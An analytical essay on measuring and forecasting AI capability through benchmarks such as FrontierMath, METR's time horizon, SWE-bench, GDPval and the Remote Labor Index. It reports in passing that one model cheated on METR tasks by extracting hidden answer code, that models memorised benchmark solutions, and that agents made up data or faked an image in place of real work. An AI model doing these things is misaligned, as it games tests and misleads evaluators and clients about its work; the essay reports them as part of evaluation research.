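OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of the life-science comparison because they refuse most of the questions, presumably as a precaution against misuse. Counting refusals as wrong answers would be reasonable for a biologist deciding which product to buy, but it would be a mistake for a forecaster assessing what AI can do. A developer can change what a model refuses without making it more capable.

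### Unsolved problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Since there is no answer key, the designers write a verifier for each problem, a program that can recognise a correct solution. This is possible only for some kinds of question, mainly those that ask for a concrete object with certain properties, which can be quite easy to check even when it is very hard to find.

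Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains the procedure. The AI gets a Python tool, a command line and web search. It makes four attempts at each problem and can write up to a million tokens in each attempt. If the verifier accepts a solution, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch AI counts it.

Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though Epoch AI's *Open Problems* states that only OpenAI has done so. A company with a verifier can check as many candidate solutions as it likes. Solutions found this way are no less correct, but OpenAI's successes are harder to compare with those of a company without a verifier.

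Adamczewski and Bloom instead require systems to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This lets them use questions that don't ask for a concrete object. They allowed each system $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none. A system that fails with $300 might succeed with $30,000, so the scores show what AI can do for $300 per problem.

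GPT-6 Astra's scores from September and October 2026 look like this when put together:

| Benchmark | Work tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Physics calculations with known answers | 98% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics with known answers | 97.6% |
| First Proof, third batch | Mathematical proofs that experts grade | 7 out of 10 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Research workflows in several sciences | 64.6% |
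| LifeSciBench | Life science | 60.3% |
| GeneBench Pro | Life science | 37.1% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Unsolved mathematics problems | 3% |

Mathematics is both near the top and at the bottom of these scores, so they don't rank the fields by how strong AI is in each. A score depends as much on how hard the designers made the tasks as on the field. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's 37.1 per cent in biology and 97.6 per cent in mathematics therefore doesn't show whether it is worse at biology.

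### Wrong answer keys

Some low scores are the designers' fault. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42 per cent. Errors were no more common among the most difficult problems, affecting 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 and 128 of the 300 in the other tiers.

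The revision raised scores but left the ranking of the models much the same. This is unsurprising, because every model that can solve a problem loses a point when the official answer is wrong. The old scores were therefore a decent guide to which model was better, but they understated how much mathematics the models could do. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent, and someone watching AI scores level off near that figure might have concluded that AI had reached its limit.

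In TheoPhysEval, the AI's answers exposed errors in the reference solutions. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers at first appeared wrong, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' solutions. After the corrections, GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The one problem it failed, which no other system solved either, required working out an equation from a picture of a curve. The researchers acknowledge that the intended solution involves some play on the wording.

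This kind of checking could miss a mistake that the physicist and the AI both made, because people look again at a solution when the AI disagrees with it. Two independent calculations are unlikely to give the same wrong number to several decimal places. But some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, so their calculations may not have been independent of the AI's.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. Most of the supposed AI mistakes they examined were faults in the question, the official answer or the grading. In one case, the AI gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the official answer was √6P/18. The grading program gave the AI no marks, even though the two expressions are equal.

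Three of the six benchmarks consist of original questions by experts, and among those the biggest change was on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from the published 32.3 per cent to 87.5 per cent after the audit, though on 54 problems rather than the original 70. Little of the increase came from rewriting questions, because the model had already scored 82.6 per cent with the auditors' own answers and grading before they changed any questions. The auditors had to work out their own answers because the official ones are kept secret to guard against contamination, a precaution that can also make errors harder to find.

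The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. On four of the six benchmarks, the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and removing bad questions from that group alone will almost certainly raise the average. CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, allows a cleaner comparison. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same grader before and after, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent.

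Faulty benchmarks can also hide progress. John Sous, a physicist who worked on the audit, notes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra does no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the uncorrected CritPt. Astra did well on TheoPhysEval, so the fault is more likely in the test than in the model.

### What a physics calculation costs

TheoPhysEval also allows a rough comparison of costs. Running GPT-6 Astra on all 50 problems cost $116.28, or $2.33 each. If a human expert earns $80 an hour (about $166,000 a year) and needs eight hours per problem, each solution costs $640, about 275 times as much.

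The saving would be smaller in practice. The researchers already had answers to compare with the AI's, but a physicist doing new work has to write out the question carefully and decide whether to trust the result. If that takes an hour, the AI's solution costs $82.33 in total, and the expert's costs only about eight times as much. Nearly all of the $82.33 pays for the physicist's hour, so the ratio would still be about eight if the model were free, and doubling the wage would barely change it. If the only way to check the answer is to redo the calculation by hand, there is no saving at all.

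The saving would be larger for experts in neighbouring specialities, who, Chandra and colleagues estimate, would take much longer than a day. A physicist who needed a 40-hour week would cost $3,200, or 39 times as much as the AI plus an hour of checking. But someone from outside the speciality is also less likely to notice a subtle mistake.

The low price applies to well-defined calculations. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.73 hours and $26.91 per task at its highest setting. The median cost was $15.24, and the most expensive 5% of runs cost over $90 each. These sums are small compared with a physicist's salary, but they are roughly ten times the cost of a TheoPhysEval problem. Longer work probably also takes longer to check.

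### Research work that is hard to score

All of these tests begin after somebody has decided what to work on. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, ask the right questions about it and turn those questions into something they can calculate. In the researchers' experience, current agents are not good at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

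Sous also thinks that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a magnetic field. No computer could have handled so many interacting electrons directly, so he guessed the form of the solution, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. A benchmark could easily test whether an AI can work out the consequences of Laughlin's guess, but testing whether an AI would have made the guess is much harder, particularly now that it is in every model's training data.

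Designers could ask experts to rate research questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed them. This would be worth doing, but it would measure how well AI matches the experts' current tastes, and a very original question might get low ratings. A better test is whether the question leads to productive research, though that can take years to find out.

Judging the importance of a result raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort its open problems by significance. The first one that AI solved, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, was a 2019 conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had been unable to prove. Brian had rated it "Moderately Interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable in an ordinary specialist journal. The AI solved the problem, but a person had chosen it and decided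 how much it mattered. According to a commentary that Epoch AI publishes with the benchmark, AI could solve every problem in the set without being superhuman at all parts of research.

Laboratory skill is difficult to score for more practical reasons. A designer can ask an AI to plan an experiment and have biologists mark the plan, but a plan can look sensible and still fail in the lab. Testing it means carrying out the experiment, which takes time and materials. If the experiment fails, the plan may have been bad, the technician may have been clumsy, or the cells may just have died. The designer would need to repeat the experiment several times, ideally with different people, to know which. Scoring one plan properly could therefore cost more than running an entire mathematics benchmark.

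## Projecting scores forward and checking old forecasts

A benchmark score describes AI only on the day of the test, so forecasters have to estimate future scores, usually by extending the past trend. Epoch AI did this in *AI in 2030*, and enough has happened since September 2025 to check several of its forecasts.

### Fitting a curve to past scores

Epoch AI collects published results on a benchmark relevant to a field of research. It keeps only those from models that were plausibly the best in the world when they appeared, to measure how fast the record is rising. It then rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, and fits an S-shaped curve to them by date.

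The S shape makes sense because scores have a floor and a ceiling. Progress tends to look slow while AI solves only a few problems, fast in the middle, and slow again when only the hardest problems are left. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where p is the score, t is the date, m is the date at which the curve reaches one half, and k is how steeply it climbs.

Converting the scores to log-odds turns this curve into a straight line. The odds of a score p are p / (1 − p), so a score of 80 per cent has odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in this case 1.39. If the S-curve is right, the log-odds equal k(t − m), so they rise by the same amount every month. A forecaster needs at least two scores to draw the line and would want more.

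The forecaster also has to choose a ceiling. Epoch AI mostly used a perfect score, although it acknowledged that mistakes in a benchmark can put a perfect score out of reach. RE-Bench has no known maximum, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 1.5, where 1 is a strong expert's solution. The choice matters little while scores are low, but a great deal when they are close to the ceiling. Because the curve never reaches its ceiling, the forecaster has to define "solved" as some level just below it, such as 95 per cent.

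Epoch AI draws a 90 per cent prediction band around each curve but says the real uncertainty is larger. The band accounts for scatter around the trend, but not for the chance that the trend will break.

### What the method assumes

The formula uses the date in place of computing power, so the forecast assumes that the computing power used in training will keep growing four- to fivefold a year. On that trend, developers would train the largest models of 2030 with about 1,000 times as much computing power as those of 2025. If growth slowed to twofold a year, and scores depended only on computing power, what used to be one year's progress would take at least two years.

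Scores also depend on factors other than training computing power, which accounts for only about 45 per cent of the variation between models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. New methods can cause sudden jumps, as happened when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI argues that the most important methods are those that make good use of more computing power. This is plausible but hard to test in advance.

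The method also assumes that the benchmark represents the work. Developers may train their models too closely to a particular test, but Epoch AI isn't very worried about this, because it happened with older benchmarks and AI still got better at the underlying tasks. That history is a good reason to trust the direction of a trend but a weaker reason to trust the projected date, since a model can reach the top score well before it masters the underlying tasks.

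The method doesn't work on a task where AI still scores zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. It works only slightly better with very low scores. Suppose AI solves one problem out of 50 and, six months later, two. Extending the line puts a score of 90 per cent almost four years away. If AI had solved three problems instead of two, the forecast would be just over two years.

### A worked example: FrontierMath Tier 4

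Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in autumn 2025 GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, set a record by solving 6 of 48 problems. OpenAI has since published scores for two later models:

| Model | Date | Score | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 1 to 7 | −1.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 83.0% | 4.9 to 1 | 1.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 40 to 1 | 3.69 |

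Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, the log-odds of solving a problem rose by 3.53 in about eight and a half months, or 0.42 a month, which means the odds grew by about half every month. A forecaster who extended that line in June would have predicted 93 per cent for September and 97.6 per cent for late November. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September, about two and a half months earlier than the line predicted.

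That error is small and may not be real. Only 41 problems count towards the later scores, so each is worth 2.4 points. The line predicted about 38 solutions, and GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40. With one fewer solution, its log-odds would have been 2.97 instead of 3.69, and with one more they would have been infinite. This close to saturation, a single problem can greatly change the apparent speed of progress.

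The GPT-5 Pro figure also predates the June 2026 correction of errors in FrontierMath, which affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. The two later scores are for the corrected version. If the errors made 19 in every 50 problems impossible to get right, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the roughly 30 it could have got right, or 20 per cent. Its log-odds would then be −1.39, and the odds would have grown by 42 per cent a month rather than 52. The September forecast would fall only from 93 to 92 per cent, because over such a short period it depends mostly on the June score. But the estimate of how fast AI improved over the year would change noticeably.

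GPT-5 Pro's score was noisy as well. Epoch AI ran the test twice, and the model solved six problems each time, but not the same six. It solved eight different problems across the two runs. Five of those were among the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen, so OpenAI's access to the other 28 doesn't explain the result.

### The 2025 forecasts and what happened

| Epoch AI's forecast in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
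|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified solved in 2026 | 80.9% in February, when OpenAI stopped reporting it |
| RE-Bench solved in 2027 | Open; METR includes its tasks in a larger set that is nearly saturated |
| FrontierMath solved as early as 2027 | 97.6% on the hardest part in September 2026 |
| Open-ended questions about biology protocols solved by 2030, with large uncertainty | Open; OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra use other biology tests |
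| Autonomous proof of substantive theorems plausible before 2030 | Happened in 2026 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified is the hardest to judge. The best score was around 70 per cent when Epoch AI made its forecast. Progress then slowed, and the score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the test at that point.

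OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 problems. An earlier model had failed to solve any of these 138 consistently, and the engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, including a function name that was not in the instructions. Others checked for features that the instructions did not require.

Models had also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. One model could recite a task and its official fix, including the line numbers, from the problem's identification number alone.

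These findings suggest a different ceiling, because about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole test, are faulty. If none of these can be solved legitimately, the highest legitimate score is about 84 per cent, only three points above the record of 80.9 per cent. By that standard Epoch AI was right, and even slightly late. But the record may have come so close to the ceiling partly because models remembered the answers. GPT-5.2, for instance, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on remembered release notes.

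OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and the Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to the same test, as the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and that an audit then found about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Because 80.3 and 30 add up to more than 100, the best-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least about a tenth of the test.

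Its results for GPT-6 Astra leave out both versions and use six other measures of coding, on which the model scored between 53 and 74. A forecast that AI will "solve" a software benchmark can be right, but a few months later the field may have moved on to tests that AI often fails.

### METR's time horizon

METR has tried to measure progress on a scale that doesn't end at 100 per cent. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. A 50 per cent time horizon of two hours means the AI should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI itself is usually several times faster than the person.

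METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimated times instead. An AI attempts each task six times. METR fits another S-shaped curve to the results, with the human time on the horizontal axis instead of the date, and finds the human time at which the AI's chance of success falls to 50 per cent.

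Users often need more than a 50 per cent chance of success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's finding that GPT-5 has a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long, but at least an 80 per cent chance only on tasks of 25 minutes or less. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

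The time horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth sped up in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Annual growth therefore rose from 3.3-fold to about 6.5-fold. Epoch AI had used the slower historical rate in *AI in 2030*.

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times never changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between one person and another, the time horizons would be wrong by more than a factor of two.

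Doublings also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### How the time horizon reached its limit

Human working time has no maximum, but METR can measure AI systems only up to the length of the tasks in its set. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, which more than doubled the number lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, METR's progress report (2026) described even the new set as nearly saturated. When an AI solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its limit is, and small decisions about the analysis start to affect the estimate. METR (2026) found,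 for example, that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones.

By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June showed how bad the problem had become, because the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its 50 per cent time horizon in three ways:

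| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. A forecaster could have used them to argue either that progress had stalled or that it had accelerated sharply.

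In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says, citing a report in The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. That would be about tenfold growth a year.

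### The direction and size of the errors

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Epoch AI thought that FrontierMath might be solved as early as 2027, but AI saturated its hardest part more than three months before the end of 2026. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40. Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate had reached 12 hours by February and that the forecast of 24 hours by December already looked much too low.

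Cotra's revised guess was over 100 hours, which now looks too high if GPT-6 Astra's working week means about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because the new set of tasks is different. Forty hours would be close to the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

Some forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI rapidly automates its own development, predicted that SWE-bench scores would reach 85 per cent by the end of that August. A commenter in tdo's discussion pointed out that the real figure was about 75. Six months later it was 80.9. If the highest score possible without memorised answers was about 84 per cent, even a perfect model could not have reached 85 without them.

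When forecasters had a trend to extend, their errors were mostly a matter of months. But no systematic benchmark for proving substantive theorems existed in 2025, so Epoch AI had to rely on judgement and said only that AI might plausibly do this before 2030. AI did it more than three years before that deadline. The forecast wasn't wrong, but it would have been of little use to anyone planning for 2026.

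The record is short, and the forecasts aren't independent. The same few models did better than expected on several tests, so one unusually good year for AI could explain most of the misses. Epoch AI's accuracy is also hard to score because "as early as 2027" and "plausible" don't come with probabilities, while Cotra gave percentiles, which are much easier to check.

### Why a good score forecast can mislead about usefulness

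In 2024, mathematicians cited by Epoch AI described the help they would expect from an AI that could solve FrontierMath. They thought it might check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work, while people chose the direction and provided the insights. AI was proving famous conjectures within about a month of saturating FrontierMath's Tier 4. Someone who had forecast the score perfectly but relied on the mathematicians to interpret it would have badly underestimated what AI could do in mathematics.

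The opposite can happen too. METR's November update included tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Nobody could have predicted these failures from the time-horizon curve, which was still rising as expected.

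Part of the explanation is that METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so outsiders can do them, and it was outsiders who set the human times. An employee who knows the project may need far less than two hours for a "two-hour" task, and much of a real job depends on such knowledge. METR also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests check it. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

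Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the latest rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing much more slowly than the extrapolation, so forecasts would probably still be too early even if 18 months were added to every date.

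## Testing whether research scores predict performance in other jobs

If research scores predict performance in other jobs, an AI system whose scores rise should also get better at bookkeeping, selling or running a warehouse, including work its developer has ignored. To test this, forecasters can check whether scores on different benchmarks rise together, and they can test AI directly on ordinary work.

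### Correlations between benchmarks

A model that ranks high on one benchmark usually ranks high on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a mathematics test predicts a model's rank in coding only somewhat less accurately than another coding test does.

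Epoch AI acknowledges that some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common, and that release dates inflate the correlations. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so two benchmarks can correlate even if scores on one don't predict scores on the other among models released around the same time. The comparison also grouped benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so it is weak evidence about office work.

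A fairer test would compare models of about the same age on both a research benchmark and ordinary work. OpenAI published suitable scores when it released GPT-5.5 in 2026. They include results on GDPval, a test in which experts compare AI's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | GDPval (AI wins or ties) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 82.3% |
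| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 67.3% |

The formula for rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four of these six models differ by two places between the two columns and the other two have the same rank in both, so Σd² is 16 and the correlation is 0.54.

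Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and five of the GDPval scores are within five points of each other. The mathematics scores did identify the model that was clearly weakest at office work, but they did not help rank the leading models. The Pro versions, which use more computing power on each answer, beat the standard versions at mathematics but did slightly worse on GDPval.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

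Because benchmarks mostly agree, Epoch AI can summarise them in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. This is the same S-shaped curve that forecasters fit to past scores, with capability in place of the date. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

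Epoch AI's software estimates every C, D and a together by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to get an ECI, because very low and very high scores carry little information. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Comparisons of progress on different tests depend heavily on the slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability accounts for both increases, but someone who saw only the scores might think that AI had improved more than twice as much at puzzles as at machine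 learning.

A forecaster can use the index to estimate how a model would do on a test it has never taken. The index also seems to measure more than skill at taking tests. Epoch AI found that when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, and that the two measures stayed closely related until METR's tasks became too easy. But the index can cover only work that someone has written a benchmark for.

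### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability gets a model that is better at all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many abilities that each have to be improved separately, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

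The scores look much the same in either case. To try to tell the two cases apart, Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum, which is the general capability that the index measures, gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variation.

The second sum is much smaller and is barely distinguishable from noise. Models rank high on it if they are good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude models and the bottom five were all OpenAI's, which is why it is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and thinks developers'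 heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. The pattern may not have lasted, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026.

Research scores are a fragile proxy for performance in other jobs if the two are correlated only because developers happen to train for both. Suppose a developer pays for training in both mathematics and payroll, and both scores rise. An economist who uses the mathematics score to predict payroll performance is unknowingly relying on how the developer spends its budget. The prediction will fail once the developer moves its money elsewhere, and it doesn't work for jobs that no developer pays to train models for. Most of those jobs have no benchmarks, so the failure wouldn't show up in the correlations.

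Epoch AI has found some evidence that skills carry over. On MirrorCode, which tests whether AI can write large programs from scratch, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in popular ones. That is encouraging, but programming in a rare language is much closer to programming in a popular one than to work such as sales.

Programming skill might also carry over because agents turn other work into programming. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four types of AI agent on the same 16 tasks. The agents wrote code for nearly everything, including design work such as a company logo, while people mostly used programs with graphical interfaces. The agents finished at least 88 per cent faster and cost over 90 per cent less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to fill gaps. Those agents are now old,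 so the quality has probably improved. If agents still work this way, better programming should help most in jobs whose results a program can produce.

### What changed between two models

The scores that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 allow a small test of whether research scores predict performance in other jobs. Gains are best compared in odds, because a rise from 90 to 95 per cent removes half of the failures, while a rise from 50 to 55 per cent removes only a tenth.

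| Benchmark | Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Research | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 |
| GeneBench Pro | Research | 32.3% | 37.1% | 1.2 |
| LifeSciBench | Research | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.02 |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design | 83.3% | 95.9% | 4.7 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | Design | 47.4% | 50.0% | 1.1 |

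Gains on Terminal-Bench Science alone would have correctly predicted a big improvement in business workflows, while LifeSciBench results would have predicted none. The gains vary at least as much among the research tests as among the others, so "research" is probably too broad a category to be a proxy for other work. The type of activity may matter more than the field, since Terminal-Bench Science and AutomationBench both require an AI to carry out many steps with software tools.

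A large change on one test is good evidence that the newer model is better at that kind of work. Terminal-Bench Science has 70 tasks, so chance might produce a gap of about ten points, but not 42. The 0.4-point change on LifeSciBench could easily be noise.

The table can't show why the scores rose together. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so the gain on AutomationBench may be unrelated to the model's progress in science. OpenAI also chose which tests to publish.

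Score levels in different rows can't be compared, because they depend on how hard the designers made each test and how people run it. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results for the same two models on the company's own version of AutomationBench. The company, an independent evaluator of AI models, got 60 and 69 per cent where OpenAI had got 18.1 and 41.4. Its version gives credit for each objective completed within a task, which may explain much of the difference. Both sets of results show an improvement in the same direction, but measured in odds it is 1.5-fold in Artificial Analysis' results and 3.2-fold in OpenAI's.

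Even among tests of office work, a model can score higher than another on one test and lower on the next. Artificial Analysis rates models on GDPval tasks with Elo points, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would be expected to win about 44 per cent of their contests. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, it scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra may have done worse on GDPval because it took only 24 turns per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

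Other companies' models have since moved further ahead on this test. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed no OpenAI model among its top 15 entries, although OpenAI's models had just proved several famous mathematical conjectures. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single ability determines performance on all tasks, at least among the leading models.

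### Tests of ordinary work

GDPval is OpenAI's attempt to measure such work directly. According to Epoch AI, GDPval's 1,320 tasks come from the highest-earning, mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each task asks for something a professional might deliver, such as a report or a spreadsheet. An expert ranks the AI's version against a professional's without knowing which is which.

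Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that experts preferred the best model's work in 47 per cent of comparisons in the first round. GPT-5.5's later score of 84.9 per cent counts ties as well as wins. Taken at face value, that score means AI now matches or beats professionals at most of these tasks.

AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI took 240 real projects from freelance markets, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with what the paid professional delivered. The main score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

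The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best automation rate rose from 2.5 per cent at the benchmark's release to 15.8 per cent (38 of 240 projects) in July 2026, with Claude Fable 5. Each AI had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts.

GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent on the freelance projects, but it won or tied 84.9 per cent of the time on GDPval. Both tests compare AI with professionals and count ties in its favour, so the gap must come mostly from differences between the tasks. Windfall Trust points out that GDPval's tasks are self-contained and have detailed instructions, while freelance clients often leave a lot unsaid. The freelance projects also involve more 3D models, video and audio. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and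 pictures made from that model. It made a crude model and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture instead.

Catching that sort of thing requires someone to open the files. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human judges. On newer models, the AI judge was too lenient. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did, though it still ranked the models in about the right order. Forecasters should therefore be careful with any estimate of AI's office skills that relies on AI marking.

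Between October 2025 and June 2026, the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 13 to over 80 per cent. Someone who used these mathematics scores to predict how well AI would do freelance work would have been right to expect rapid progress, but badly wrong to expect AI to complete most of the projects by July.

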